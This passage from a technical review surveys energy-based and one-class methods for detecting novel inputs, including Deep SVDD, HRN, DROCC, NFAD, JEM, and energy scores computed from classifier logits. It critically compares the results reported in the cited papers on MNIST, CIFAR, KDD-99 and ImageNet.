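Many of the averages come from runs that differed widely. The average of 0.885 on KDD-99 has a standard deviation of 0.152, and the 0.571 it is compared with has one of 0.213. Borisyak and colleagues repeated each experiment "multiple times" but don't say how many. With ten runs each, the difference of 0.314 would have a standard error of about 0.08, so the gain is probably real. Many of the smaller differences on images are less certain, although results there vary partly because some classes are harder than others, which affects every method. Several one-class entries for HIGGS and SUSY have a standard deviation of 0.000, which is what a single run would give.

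The reported results also vary between papers. The later *NFAD* paper describes the task in the same way but lists the RMSProp version with one known attack class at 0.960 instead of 0.824, with a standard deviation of 0.017 instead of 0.237.

*NFAD* also appears to reverse some scores. The two-class network with two known attack classes scored 0.300 in the original paper but 0.700 in *NFAD*, with the same standard deviation of 0.182. The classifier on autoencoder features goes from 0.315 to 0.685, also with an unchanged standard deviation. Each new value is one minus the old one, which is how AUROC changes when a detector's ranking is reversed. The lower figures are fairer, because it takes a test on labelled anomalies to know that a ranking needs reversing.

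### Deep SVDD and its two scores on MNIST

The weakest baseline on MNIST deserves a closer look. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, introduced Deep SVDD in two versions. The simpler one minimises the mean squared distance from the fixed centre c, plus weight decay. The other also learns a radius R:

R² + (1/(νn)) × sum of max(0, distance² − R²) + weight decay

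Here n is the number of training inputs, and the distance is measured from c to the network's output. The first term shrinks the sphere, the second penalises inputs left outside it, and ν sets the balance between the two. Ruff and colleagues prove that ν controls the share of training inputs outside the sphere, so a user who expects 5% contamination can set ν accordingly. They recompute R by a line search every few passes through the data.

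Neither version of Deep SVDD pushes any input away from the centre, and Ruff and colleagues prove that a single bias term in a hidden layer is enough to allow the collapse described in the first section. The method therefore relies on the assumption that a network that cannot easily learn a constant function will map unfamiliar inputs away from the centre.

Borisyak and colleagues report an average of 0.641 for Deep SVDD on MNIST, where the task is to separate one digit from the other nine. *HRN* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) lists 0.948 for the same method and task. Hu, Wang and colleagues took baseline figures from the original papers whenever possible. The gap is smaller on CIFAR-10, where Borisyak and colleagues report 0.546 and *HRN* lists 0.648.

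Part of the gap may come from tuning, because Hu and colleagues note that the original Deep SVDD results are the best test scores over a range of settings. Tuning alone seems unlikely to account for a difference of 0.3. Matching architectures across methods may also have contributed, since Deep SVDD depends on a suitable network far more than EOPE does. Partial collapse would produce a score like 0.641, but the published results don't establish the cause.

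Either way, the baseline made the energy loss look better than it was. Deep SVDD scored 0.948, well above the best one-class EOPE result of 0.793 and slightly above the 0.942 that EOPE reached with ten labelled anomalies. Older methods without neural networks also beat one-class EOPE on MNIST. Hu and colleagues list 0.913 for a one-class support vector machine, which uses a kernel function to separate the data from the origin, and 0.859 for isolation forest, which detects inputs that random splits of the features quickly isolate.

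### HRN penalises the slope of the logit

Hu and colleagues also proposed a penalty of their own. HRN needs neither negative samples nor an integral over Ω. Its loss is

L(g) = mean of log(1 + exp(−g(x))) + λ × mean of ‖∇ₓg(x)‖ⁿ

where both means are over familiar inputs and ‖∇ₓg(x)‖ is the steepness of the logit with respect to the input. A grid search on MNIST gave λ = 0.1 and n = 12, and they used these values on every other dataset.

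It isn't obvious why a flatter logit should fall off away from the data. A constant logit has no slope, so a network that could simply raise its last bias would bring both terms to zero. The network that Hu and colleagues analyse has no bias terms, and this turns out to be essential. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the logit, which implies

g(x) = x · ∇ₓg(x)

The logit therefore can't exceed the length of x times the slope. HRN scales every input to length 1 and subtracts the mean of its features, so the logit can't exceed the slope. The network can raise this limit only by increasing the slope, which increases the penalty.

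If the logit equals the slope s, the loss is log(1 + exp(−s)) + 0.1s¹², which is lowest at about s = 0.88. Hu and colleagues measured an average slope of 0.872 on MNIST, close to this minimum. Even the most familiar inputs therefore get an output of only about 0.71. The penalty thus keeps the logit in a range where the first term still responds to differences between inputs.

The logit falls away from the familiar inputs because it depends on direction. In a network with a single linear layer, g(x) = w · x, and the best w points roughly towards the average familiar input, so the score is the similarity between an input and a template. More layers allow more complicated patterns, but the penalty still acts only at familiar inputs. HRN therefore depends on novel inputs having a different pattern of features from familiar ones. It can't detect an input that differs only in overall scale, such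 as a much brighter copy of a familiar image, because the normalisation removes that difference.

The ablation experiments, in which Hu and colleagues removed parts of the method, separate the effects of the loss and the normalisation:

| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar loss alone | 0.554 | 0.571 | 0.526 |
| With slope penalty | 0.809 | 0.761 | 0.553 |
| With slope penalty and normalisation | 0.976 | 0.928 | 0.713 |
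| With weight decay and normalisation | 0.914 | 0.901 | 0.667 |

Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. The first row supports adding a second term, since the network without one does little better than chance. The slope penalty helps a great deal on MNIST, but hardly at all on CIFAR-10 unless the inputs are also normalised. With normalisation, even weight decay does well, and replacing weight decay with the slope penalty adds between 0.03 and 0.06. Much of HRN's success therefore comes from normalising the inputs.

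HRN also tolerates contaminated training data. When Hu and colleagues added images from other classes at a ratio of 20%, the MNIST score dropped to 0.927 and the CIFAR-10 score to 0.704. They raised the CIFAR-10 score to 0.966 by using a feature extractor pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, after removing 229 classes resembling those in CIFAR-10. No change of penalty on raw pixels improved the score by nearly as much.

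On KDD-99, HRN achieved an F1 of 0.988 and isolation forest 0.947. These figures can't be compared with those of Borisyak and colleagues, because the metrics differ and because Hu and colleagues treated the majority class as familiar. About 80% of the records in their sample are attacks, so their detector was learning to spot normal traffic.

### DROCC searches for negatives near the data

Instead of scattering negative samples across Ω, Goyal, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *DROCC*, looked for them right beside the training inputs. Leaving out weight decay, their loss for each familiar input x is

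log(1 + exp(−g(x))) + μ × max of log(1 + exp(g(x̃))), over points x̃ with r ≤ ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ γr

The maximum picks out the point in a thin shell around x that the network currently finds most familiar. The radius r is small, γ is usually 2 and μ sets the weight of the negatives. The search goes as follows:

1. Start from x plus random Gaussian noise.
2. Take a step of fixed length in the direction that raises the logit fastest.
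3. If the point has left the shell, move it back along the line to x. With r = 1, a point at distance 0.5 moves out to 1, and a point at distance 3 moves in to 2.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, then train the network to reject the result.

DROCC resembles contrastive divergence, except that it adds no noise after the start and keeps each generated point at least a distance r from the training input. Collapse is no longer a solution, because a network with a constant output can't accept the inputs and reject their neighbours.

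Goyal and colleagues' method relies on the assumption that familiar inputs form a well-sampled, low-dimensional surface inside a space with many more dimensions, so that most points a small distance away are anomalous. If the surface has 10 dimensions and the space has 784, a random step of length r from the surface ends about 0.99r away from it on average, because nearly every direction leads off it. If the data instead fill the space, as samples from a one-dimensional normal distribution do, the shell around each training point is full of familiar inputs, and training pushes their logits down.

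A deliberate search could also return to the surface. The original definition of the shell excluded this by requiring x̃ to be at least r from every training input, but checking every distance took too much computation. Goyal and colleagues dropped the requirement. They report that the search doesn't return to the surface in practice, but give the negatives a lower weight as a precaution.

DROCC's loss has no term for points more than γr from all the training data. The method in effect assumes that a network that rejects the data's near neighbours will also reject everything farther away, but a ReLU network may not.

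DROCC scored about 0.97 with either the digit 3 or the digit 8 as the familiar class. A rival method that trains a network to recognise flips and rotations scored 0.957 on the 3 but 0.646 on the 8, which looks much the same when flipped. On CIFAR-10, Goyal and colleagues report gains of up to 20% over baselines that include Deep SVDD. The 20% is for the most favourable class, so it is a poor guide to the average gain.

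They also extended DROCC to the setting of the (1+ε)-class loss. Their example is a voice assistant that wakes on the name "Marvin". A two-class network may learn to detect only "Mar", and will then also wake on "Martha" or "marvelous". Adding the two-class loss on known negatives to the DROCC loss gives a method much like OPE, but with nearby points instead of uniform ones. A more elaborate version uses the known negatives to learn which directions matter when measuring distance, and improves on standard baselines by up to 10%.

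Known anomalies may also be needed for tuning. *Universal Anomaly Detection at the LHC* (2024) applied DROCC to particle collisions at the Large Hadron Collider and trained it only on background events. But its validation data included known signals, which stabilised the AUROC and guided the choice of settings, so only the training was one-class.

### NFAD draws anomalies from the tails of a flow

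*NFAD* (2021), whose authors include Ryzhikov and Borisyak, replaces the sampling chains with a normalising flow. This is an invertible network that turns a Gaussian variable z into an input x. Because it is invertible, it gives the density exactly:

p(x) = p(z) / |det J|

where |det J| is the factor by which the network stretches volume around z. The method first trains the flow on familiar inputs by maximum likelihood. It then draws z from the tails of the Gaussian, converts these points into surrogate anomalies and trains an ordinary classifier to separate the familiar inputs from a mixture of surrogate and known anomalies. Training needs no Markov chains.

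A point in the tail of z is not necessarily a rare input. If the density of z at that point is 100 times lower than at the centre, but the network shrinks volume there 100 times more, the two corresponding inputs have equal density. Ryzhikov and colleagues therefore penalise the flow for changing volume, using the mean of (log |det J|)². A strong penalty keeps the tails of z aligned with those of the input distribution but makes the flow less flexible in fitting the data.

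Even a perfect flow can give the classifier an odd target, in which every tail input has the same ideal logit, however rare it is. Suppose the flow preserves volume and the tail contains a share α of familiar inputs. The surrogates then have density p(x)/α in the tail and zero elsewhere, so the ideal logit is log α throughout the tail and unbounded in the body of the data. With α = 0.05, the ideal logit in the tail is −3.0. The classifier learns from the loss where the edge of the tail lies, but any finer ranking has to come from the smoothness of the network.

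In many dimensions, the tail also lies closer to the data. In two dimensions, a point where the outermost 5% of a Gaussian begins is about twice as far from the centre as a typical point. In 784 dimensions it is only about 4% further out. *NFAD* therefore assumes that novel inputs lie just beyond the edge of the familiar data, or far enough out for the classifier to extrapolate correctly. Ryzhikov and colleagues found that the method works best when the familiar data have one cluster with a convex edge. On a toy dataset of two crescents, the flow joined them with a bridge, because a continuous network can't split one Gaussian into two pieces.

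The method can be compared with EOPE and Deep SAD using the reported AUROCs. Deep SAD, from *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019), extends Deep SVDD to labelled anomalies without assuming that they resemble one another.

| Known anomalies | Best EOPE version | Deep SAD | *NFAD* |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDD-99, none | 0.765 | 0.803 | 0.981 |
| KDD-99, 1 class | 0.960 | 0.868 | 0.984 |
| MNIST, none | 0.793 | 0.636 | 0.682 |
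| MNIST, 1 class | 0.942 | 0.859 | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-10, none | 0.565 | 0.532 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-10, 1 class | 0.678 | 0.653 | 0.800 |
| Omniglot, none | 0.710 | 0.832 | 0.567 |
| Omniglot, 1 class | 0.821 | 0.856 | 0.727 |

On KDD-99, *NFAD* scored slightly higher than the robust autoencoder's 0.972 without any known attacks, which EOPE could not do. However, the table shows the better of two types of flow, and the other scored 0.704. Choosing between them requires labelled attacks, and Ryzhikov and colleagues likewise suggest using known anomalies to decide where the tail should begin.

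The gain on CIFAR-10 with ten known anomalies is the largest on images, but the surrogates may not account for all of it. *NFAD* used the classification head of its flow network there, while Borisyak and colleagues used a standard convolutional network for EOPE. On MNIST and Omniglot, *NFAD* did worse than EOPE in both rows. Ryzhikov and colleagues attribute its weaker image results to the flow, which tends to respond to local detail in an image rather than to what the image depicts.

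## The logits of a multi-class classifier as an energy score, 2019–2026

The methods so far train a single logit to detect novelty. Many systems already run a classifier with several familiar classes, such as ten kinds of photograph, and reusing its K logits f₁(x), …, f_K(x) would save a lot of work. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, showed that these logits define an energy without changing the network.

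### From K logits to one energy

The derivation takes three steps.

1. Treat the exponential of each logit as an unnormalised joint density of the input x and the class k: p(x, k) = exp(f_k(x)) / Z.
2. Sum over the classes to get the density of the input alone: p(x) = Σ_k exp(f_k(x)) / Z.
3. Take the negative logarithm and drop log Z, which is the same for every input: E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(f_k(x)).

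Dividing the joint density by p(x) cancels Z and gives back the ordinary softmax, so the classifier's predictions stay as they were.

Suppose three logits are 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, which sum to 58.3, so the class log-sum-exp is 4.07 and the energy is −4.07. The class log-sum-exp is at least as large as the largest logit and exceeds it by at most log K, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand.

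Two different sums appear here, and the literature calls both of them a partition function. The class sum Σ_k exp(f_k(x)) has K terms, belongs to one input and takes a single pass through the network to compute exactly. The input partition function is

Z = ∫_Ω Σ_k exp(f_k(x)) dx

which covers every input in Ω and is as hard to compute as before. Grathwohl and colleagues reserve the name for Z, while Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use it for the class sum. A detector needs only the class sum. Z matters only in training, and only if the loss contains log p(x).

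The single-logit classifier is the special case of a two-class network with logits 0 and g(x), where the softmax probability of the second class is the sigmoid of g(x). The class log-sum-exp is log(1 + exp(g(x))), which the uniform term in the OPE loss averages over Ω. The input partition function of this two-class model is |Ω| + ∫_Ω exp(g(x)) dx. Its logarithm, minus log |Ω|, is the bound that Borisyak and colleagues obtained from Jensen's inequality. When they moved from uniform noise to an energy penalty, they therefore replaced the mean of a class log-sum-exp with the logarithm of an input partition function.

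### Joint training with Langevin samples

Grathwohl and colleagues named their model JEM, for joint energy-based model. They trained it to maximise

log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

where y is the correct class. The first part is the usual cross-entropy with its sign reversed, and its gradient is exact. The gradient of the second part needs samples from the model, which came from persistent Langevin chains. Each update does the following:

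1. Compute the cross-entropy on a labelled batch.
2. Take starting points for the chains from a store of 10,000 earlier samples, but start a chain from uniform noise with probability 5%.
3. Move each chain 20 steps up the slope of the class log-sum-exp, with a little Gaussian noise.
4. Raise the class log-sum-exp on the familiar inputs and lower it on the samples.
5. Add the samples to the store.

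(The published listing has the sign of step 4 reversed, but the gradient in the main text is right.)

Short chains give a biased gradient, and splitting the objective into log p(y | x) and log p(x) keeps that bias away from the class predictions. When Grathwohl and colleagues trained on log p(x | y) instead, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 30.1%. JEM reached 92.9%, compared with 93.6% for the same network trained with cross-entropy alone.

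The chains behave more like gradient ascent on the model's log-density than like sampling, because they add too little noise. With the chosen step size, correct Langevin noise would have a standard deviation of about 1.4, which would swamp pixels that range from −1 to 1. Grathwohl and colleagues used a standard deviation of 0.01 and acknowledge that the result is no longer a valid MCMC sampler.

Training was slow and unstable. One Langevin step takes about as much compute as one ordinary training update, so 20 steps make each update take roughly 21 times as much. Chains that started afresh at every update needed at least 80 steps, and the models trained with them still eventually diverged. With persistent chains, the store occasionally returned a sample with higher energy than random noise. Its gradient was orders of magnitude larger than the others and could ruin the model. Clipping the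 gradients or the energies either failed to prevent this or made the model worse. The researchers usually restarted from a saved copy with a new random seed, and late in training they doubled the number of steps.

The detection results, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, are AUROCs:

| Network and score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Celebrity faces | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier, confidence | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
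| JEM, confidence | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| JEM, energy | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| JEM, steepness of the energy | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

JEM is the only network here whose training targets the energy, yet the energy is the worst of its three scores on all three sets of photographs. The energy is perfect on uniform noise, probably because some sampling chains start there and training lowers the logits along their paths. Similarly, Hein and colleagues found that penalties on noise worked where the sample points fell.

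Part of the problem may come from differences between classes. Grathwohl and colleagues found that the log-density clusters around a different mean for each class. Automobiles had the highest values, and the 100 generated images with the highest log-density were all automobiles. A single threshold will then reject some familiar classes much more often than others. The density can also fail as a novelty score even when the model fits well, as the next section explains.

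### The energy of an unchanged classifier

Liu and colleagues dropped the generative training and computed the same energy from a classifier trained only with cross-entropy. Its AUROC was 0.91 on house numbers, 0.87 on CIFAR-100 and 0.78 on celebrity faces. The first two are well above the results for JEM's energy, though the JEM figures come from the original paper, which used a different network. The score has no settings to tune and takes almost no extra computation.

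The usual alternative is the softmax confidence, which relates to the energy by a simple identity:

log(confidence) = largest logit − class log-sum-exp = largest logit + E(x)

The log of the softmax confidence is the sum of the largest logit and the energy. Familiar inputs tend to have a high largest logit and a low energy, so the two partly cancel and the confidence loses information about how high the logits are overall. Liu and colleagues give the example of a CIFAR-10 image with a confidence of 1.0 and an image of a house number with a confidence of 0.99. Their energies, −11.19 and −7.11, are much easier to tell apart.

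They compared the two scores on six sets of novel images. Using energy instead of confidence lowered the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0% with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, and from 80.4% to 73.6% with CIFAR-100. The gain on CIFAR-10 was smaller by AUROC, which rose only from 0.909 to 0.919 on average. On photographs of textures, the FPR95 improved from 59.3% to 52.8% but the AUROC dropped from 0.885 to 0.852, because energy ranked the inputs better around the 95% threshold and worse elsewhere.

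### Why cross-entropy does not fix the energy

The cross-entropy loss does not determine a classifier's energy, because adding the same number c(x) to all K logits of an input changes the energy by −c(x) but leaves the softmax, and therefore the loss, unchanged. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy alone, Liu and colleagues' description of the energy as provably aligned with the density of the inputs is therefore too strong.

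The logits (10, 0, 0) and (110, 100, 100) both give the first class a probability of 0.9999, but their energies are about −10 and −110. Since c can differ for every input, the loss allows any ranking of inputs by energy. For any function r(x), adding c(x) = −r(x) − log Σ_k exp(f_k(x)) to every logit gives a classifier with the same predictions and loss, and an energy of exactly r(x). This is the multi-class version of the problem in the first section, where a loss near zero was compatible with every ranking of inputs. JEM's second term depends on c(x), so JEM uses this freedom to store the density.

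Liu and colleagues argue that training nevertheless lowers the energy of familiar inputs. This is partly right. Take a small gradient step on the logits of one training input whose correct class is y. The class log-sum-exp then changes in proportion to

p_y − Σ_k p_k²

where p_k is the softmax probability of class k. With probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 and the first class correct, this is 0.085, so the energy goes down. If the second class is correct, it is −0.765, and the energy goes up. At equal probabilities or complete certainty it is zero. Training therefore tends to lower the energy of inputs that the network classifies correctly, but only as a side effect of separating the classes.

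The optimiser also narrows the choice of c(x), even though the loss doesn't. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the K logits is p_k for each wrong class and p_y − 1 for the correct one, and these numbers sum to zero. In a network with a linear last layer, plain gradient descent thus never changes the sum of the K weight vectors in that layer. Weight decay shrinks this sum towards zero. (Adam rescales each weight's step separately, so the cancellation is no longer exact.) Once the sum is zero, every input has the same mean logit. If that mean is zero too, the energy becomes

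E(x) = mean of log p_k(x) over the K classes

The energy can then be computed from the softmax probabilities alone. Confidence depends only on the largest probability, whereas energy also depends on how small the others are. With two classes, the two scores rank inputs in the same order.

Liu and colleagues also tried the score T log Σ_k exp(f_k(x)/T) and found that raising the temperature T from 1 to 1,000 made detection worse. This score approaches the largest logit as T falls towards zero, and the mean logit plus a constant as T grows. Cross-entropy does not train the mean logit, which may explain why detection got worse.

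### The density objection

In *Density-driven Regularization for Out-of-distribution Detection* (NeurIPS 2022), Huang, Wang and colleagues objected that reading the energy as a log-density assumes that exp(f_k(x)) is proportional to the true joint density of x and k. The classification loss concerns only the probability of the class given the input, so nothing enforces this assumption.

Because Z is a constant, a lower energy means a higher value of the density that the network defines. *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses this common argument to take a lower energy as a sign of higher density, but the argument doesn't show that the network's density resembles the one that produced the data.

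A detector needs only a useful ranking, and the energy often provides one. The comparison by Huang and colleagues supports this. They tested three networks trained on CIFAR-100 against 11 sets of novel images. Using energy instead of confidence lowered the average FPR95 from 81.9% to 81.2% on one network, from 83.7% to 76.5% on another, and from 79.4% to 68.8% on the third. Even the best of these results is poor, since the detector still accepts about 69% of novel images. Two of the three networks accepted every image of Gaussian noise with either score.

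Huang and colleagues added two penalties to correct the energy. One uses the fact that the joint density, integrated over all inputs, must equal each class's true share. In each training batch, this penalty averages exp(f_k(x)) for each class k, divides by the total across classes, and compares the result with the share of images in that class.

The check is flawed because it replaces an integral over all inputs with an average over training images, which are not spread evenly. Suppose two classes are equally common, but one fills a volume of 1 and the other a volume of 10. The correct density is ten times higher in the class with the smaller volume, and it fails the check because a batch average gives the classes shares of 91% and 9% instead of 50% each.

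The other penalty is more like the methods of earlier sections. Its negative samples are copies of the training images altered by random cropping, geometric distortion and substituting uniform noise. The penalty lowers the class log-sum-exp on these copies relative to the originals, and any such comparison between inputs depends on c(x).

With both penalties and no real outliers in training, the average FPR95 on the second network fell from 76.5% to 13.4%. However, the FPR95 rose from 77.9% to 88.5% on CIFAR-10, which had the most similar photographs.

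### Fine-tuning with two margins

Liu and colleagues fixed the level of the energy more directly. They took a trained classifier and continued training it with the loss

cross-entropy + λ [mean of max(0, E(x) − m_in)² over familiar inputs + mean of max(0, m_out − E(x))² over outliers]

with λ = 0.1. The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of pictures from the web, after the removal of every image that also appears in CIFAR. Familiar inputs incur a penalty if their energy is above the margin m_in, and outliers if theirs is below m_out.

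With m_in = −23 and m_out = −5, a familiar image with energy −20 adds 9 to its term, and so does an outlier with energy −8. An outlier with energy −3 adds nothing. The paper lists −3, −5 and −7 as candidates for m_in and values from −15 to −27 for m_out, but these ranges must be swapped. With m_in = −5 and m_out = −23, familiar images and outliers could all have energy −10 without penalty, and no gap would form between them.

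Liu and colleagues also tried a single margin on the difference between familiar and outlier energies. The difference settled during training, but the energies did not. This is expected, because adding the same constant to every logit of every input leaves the difference unchanged.

The main baseline was Outlier Exposure, a method by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich that trains the classifier to give every class the same probability on the outliers. In the fine-tuning comparison, both methods used the same outliers and training settings. On CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 was 8.5% for Outlier Exposure and 3.3% for energy fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100, it was 58.1% for Outlier Exposure and 47.6% for energy fine-tuning. Classification hardly suffered, with test error falling from 5.2% to 4.9% on CIFAR-10 and rising from 24.0% to 24.6% on CIFAR-100.

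Equal probabilities can occur at any energy, because ten logits of 5 and ten logits of −5 give the same softmax. Outlier Exposure therefore controls the confidence but does not constrain c(x), while the two margins determine the energy on both groups.

The improvement over the unchanged classifier depends heavily on the outliers. Like the test images, they are real pictures, so they act more like the known anomalies in the OPE loss than like uniform noise. The penalty also stops once an outlier passes its margin, whereas log Z keeps lowering the logit wherever it is high. Neither margin term applies to regions of Ω that contain no familiar inputs or outliers.

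### What happens far from the data

As the first section explained, Hein and colleagues proved that every logit of a ReLU network eventually changes at a constant rate along a straight line going outward from the origin. The reason is that the network has finitely many linear pieces, all convex, so a point moving outward can't return to a piece it has left. At αx, for a large enough factor α, every logit therefore has the form

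f_k(αx) = α s_k + a_k

with a fixed slope s_k and a fixed constant a_k. If one slope is larger than the rest, the confidence tends to 1.

The confidence depends only on the differences between slopes, but the energy depends on the largest slope itself. Three sets of slopes with the same differences show the effect, with all the constants a_k set to zero:

| Slopes of the three logits | Confidence at α = 10 | Energy at α = 10 | Energy as α grows |
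|---|---|---|---|
| 2, −1, −1 | 1.00 | −20 | falls without limit |
| 0, −3, −3 | 1.00 | 0 | stays near zero |
| −1, −4, −4 | 1.00 | 10 | rises without limit |

In the last row, the energy correctly marks distant inputs as novel even though the classifier's confidence is complete. Ordinary training, however, favours the first row. If the weight vectors of the last layer sum to zero, as they tend to under gradient descent with weight decay, the slopes also sum to zero. The largest slope is then positive unless all are zero, so the energy falls without limit in almost every direction. This makes the score unreliable far from the data, although the same tendency makes it informative nearby.

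Images have a limited pixel range, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. To test whether the problem persists within that range, Hein and colleagues multiplied noise images until the network was 99.9% confident, then forced the pixels back to values between 0 and 1. Plain networks still gave at least 98.7% of the resulting images a confidence above 95% on each of the four datasets. Bounding Ω therefore removes the infinite limit, but the network may still be falsely confident within the bounds.

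Their remedies, described in the first section, penalise high confidence on noise images. Half of these images had uniformly random pixels, and half were training images with shuffled pixels. All were then blurred and had their contrast adjusted. The stronger version searches for confident neighbours in 40 gradient steps, changing no pixel by more than 0.3.

After this stronger training, the share of forced-back images with a confidence above 95% was zero on MNIST and CIFAR-100, 3.4% on CIFAR-10 and 50.2% on house numbers. The training also helped on some real images. For a network trained on house numbers, the FPR95 on photographs of classrooms fell from 32.4% to 8.4% with plain noise and to 1.2% with the search. For one trained on handwritten digits, the FPR95 on handwritten letters fell only from 37.4% to 35.8% with plain noise and to 31.3% with the search.

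Because this penalty acts on probabilities, it has the same limitation as Outlier Exposure. Ten equal logits satisfy it whatever their value, so a network can learn to predict equal probabilities for noise without giving it higher energy. If the energy will be the score, it is better to penalise the energy directly.

A radial basis function network can avoid the problem. Each of its logits is a weighted sum of terms exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²), one for each training input x_l. These terms vanish far from the data, so every logit tends to zero, the probabilities become equal and the energy tends to −log K. Hein and colleagues also prove a bound on the distance required. With γ = 1, ten classes and weights whose differences sum to at most 100, every probability is within 0.01 of one tenth when the nearest training input is at least 2.7 away. They offer this as proof that such classifiers exist, and leave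 open how to get the same guarantee from a deep network.

Limiting the features that feed the last layer takes less computation. Zhu and colleagues use the mean μ and standard deviation σ that batch normalisation, a common type of layer, already stores for each feature. If a value is more than λ standard deviations from the mean, they replace it with the value at that limit. With μ = 1, σ = 2 and λ = 1.5, a feature of 9 becomes 4. On ImageNet, computing the energy from these limited features reduced the average FPR95 by up to 5.1 percentage points compared with the best earlier method.

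Zhu and colleagues justify the cut-off by the rarity of extreme features in training. It also helps by bounding every feature that enters the last layer, and therefore the logits, so the energy cannot fall without limit. The choice of λ is a compromise, because a low value also distorts the features of familiar images.

### When energy beats confidence and when it loses

The early comparisons used small images with 10 or 100 classes. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, tested networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet against six sets of novel images. They included a third score, the largest logit on its own. The average FPR95 for four of the networks was:

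| Network | Confidence | Largest logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d | 77.8% | 80.3% | 86.1% |
| MobileNetV3 | 75.0% | 66.4% | 64.3% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 56.8% | 55.9% | 63.7% |
| Swin Transformer | 54.2% | 47.9% | 48.7% |

Energy ranked first on one network, second on another and last on the remaining two. Across all six networks, the largest logit had a lower average FPR95 than confidence (54.5% against 58.3%), but confidence had a slightly higher AUROC (0.821 against 0.819). No score is best in every case, and the ranking depends on both the network and the novel images.

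Shijo and colleagues trace the differences to the logits below the largest one. High values of these logits make an input look more familiar under the energy score but less familiar under the confidence score. A score based on the largest logit alone does not use them. The right treatment depends on whether a given network's lower-ranked logits are higher for familiar or for novel inputs.

With many classes, the smaller logits can together outweigh the largest one in the energy score. For example, a familiar image might have a largest logit of 8 and 999 others at 2, while a novel image has a largest logit of 7 and 999 others at 3.

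| Score | Familiar image | Novel image | Correct order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 8 | 7 | yes |
| Confidence | 0.29 | 0.05 | yes |
| Energy | −9.25 | −9.96 | no |

In the class sum of the novel image, the 999 small logits contribute far more than the largest logit. With only ten classes and the same values, the energies would be −8.02 and −7.15, and the order would be correct. This is one reason to distrust results from CIFAR-10 when choosing a score for a classifier with many classes.

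Shijo and colleagues propose choosing the useful logits separately for each network. They sort each image's logits by size and select the ranks that separate training images from artificial outliers. Some outliers are equal blends of two training images from different classes, and others are unlikely feature vectors from a Gaussian fitted to the training features. Each selected rank counts towards familiarity if its average logit is higher for training images than for outliers, and against it if lower. This method lowered the average FPR95 by 6.7 points compared with using the largest logit alone. The improvement shows that lower-ranked logits contain useful information, but that a fixed formula such as the class log-sum-exp can combine them badly.

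A study of a practical task found little difference between the fixed formulas. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, trained a network to recognise four diseases and healthy leaves in photographs of apple trees. The novel images showed cars, textures and flowers. The AUROCs were:

| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| Energy, unchanged network | 0.516 | 0.777 | 0.404 |
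| Separate sigmoid for each class | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| Extra class for outliers | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The figures don't support Shah's description of the unchanged network's energy as a meaningful improvement over confidence. Energy did 0.034 better than confidence on cars and 0.011 worse on flowers, and both scores ranked flowers as more familiar than the apple leaves. At the usual threshold, each score accepted more than 99% of the cars and flowers.

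The row for separate sigmoids fits the shift argument. The network makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class, so adding a constant to all five logits changes every prediction. Unlike softmax cross-entropy, the loss therefore fixes the overall level of the logits on familiar inputs. Switching to separate sigmoids nearly doubled the AUROC on flowers and needed no outliers. The score is the largest of the five outputs, so it ranks inputs exactly as the largest logit does.

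Energy fine-tuning reduced the FPR95 on flowers from 99.6% to 21.2% and lowered balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over the five classes) by about one percentage point. It used 1,600 outlier images, far fewer than Liu and colleagues had. Shah set the margins from the network's own energies, with m_in as the median for familiar validation images and m_out as the median for outliers, rather than reusing values from a network with a different energy scale. The learning rate had to be low because otherwise the energy penalty dominated the loss before the gap between familiar and outlier energies could form.

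Judging by the last row, an ordinary classifier with one extra class made better use of the outliers than the energy loss did. Shah excludes the extra class from the comparison and treats it as an upper bound because it has labelled outliers from the start, but energy fine-tuning uses the same 1,600 images and also treats them as outliers. The main difference is that the network with the extra class started from general ImageNet weights rather than from the finished leaf classifier. The results come from one small dataset and limited tuning, so they may not carry over to other tasks.

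Shah also measured the distance from each image's features to those of its five nearest training images. In the unchanged network, this distance gave an AUROC of 0.81 on flowers, about twice that of confidence or energy. (In this comparison, the text gives confidence as 0.58 instead of 0.415; 0.58 is roughly what reversing the ranking would give.) After energy fine-tuning, the feature distance reached 0.98 and the energy 0.95. The unchanged network's features therefore already separated flowers from leaves, but its last layer lost most of that difference when it converted them to logits.

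## Novel inputs that receive low energy, and the remedies tried, 2018–2026

Training the energy more carefully can repair a last layer that discards useful information, but it does not guarantee good detection. A model can learn the density of the familiar data closely and still give some novel inputs lower energy than the familiar ones. Some of these inputs lie where the learned density is high, and others keep a low energy because training never draws negative samples near them.

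### House numbers that look more familiar than the training photographs

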